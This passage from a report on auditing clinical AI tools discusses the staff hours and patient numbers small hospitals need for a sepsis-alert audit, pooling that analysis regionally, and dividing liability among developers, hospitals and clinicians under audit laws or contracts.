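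Staff time is a harder problem. The Stanford team needed an average of 115 person-hours per audit. At that rate, auditing ten tools would take 1,150 hours, more than half of one employee's working year. A small hospital also has too few patients for a reliable comparison between groups. With 2,000 admissions a year and the same mix as the invented hospital, it would have 120 sepsis cases, 24 of them in group B. It could reliably detect only gaps in sensitivity of about 31 points or more, so even a perfect audit would miss most real differences.

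Small hospitals should pool their counts and have a regional centre or university hospital do the analysis. Exempting them from audits would save them money but leave their patients with less protection. Each hospital would still check its own data feed, threshold and calibration, which takes fewer cases than comparing groups. Somebody has to pay for the shared analysis, and there is demand for public help. In June 2026 HHS reported that the health sector wanted support with governance and with evaluating AI tools (Olsen, 2026, *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information*).

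### Unclear responsibility

Suppose the alert fails to go off for a patient in group B, whose blood results are late, and the patient dies. The developer trained a model that works poorly without those results. The hospital knew this from its audit but kept the alert running. The nurse had stopped using the old checklist. Each can blame the other two, and the vendor's contract may also limit its liability to the hospital.

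The American Medical Association, which represents US physicians, wants to divide responsibility among physicians, developers and health care organisations (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). Physicians have an interest in sharing liability, but the division is sensible because each party controls something the others can't change. The AI Act similarly gives separate duties to the developer and the organisation that uses the system, and a hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the developer's duties.

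An audit law could assign each step to one named party. The developer would supply the version history, the documents and black-box access. The hospital would test the system on its own patients, publish the results and decide whether to keep using it. Clinicians would be responsible for how they respond to an alert, but not for a fault that the hospital knew about but did not disclose to them. Until such a law exists, a hospital can write the same division of responsibilities into its contracts and name the person with the authority to switch the system off.
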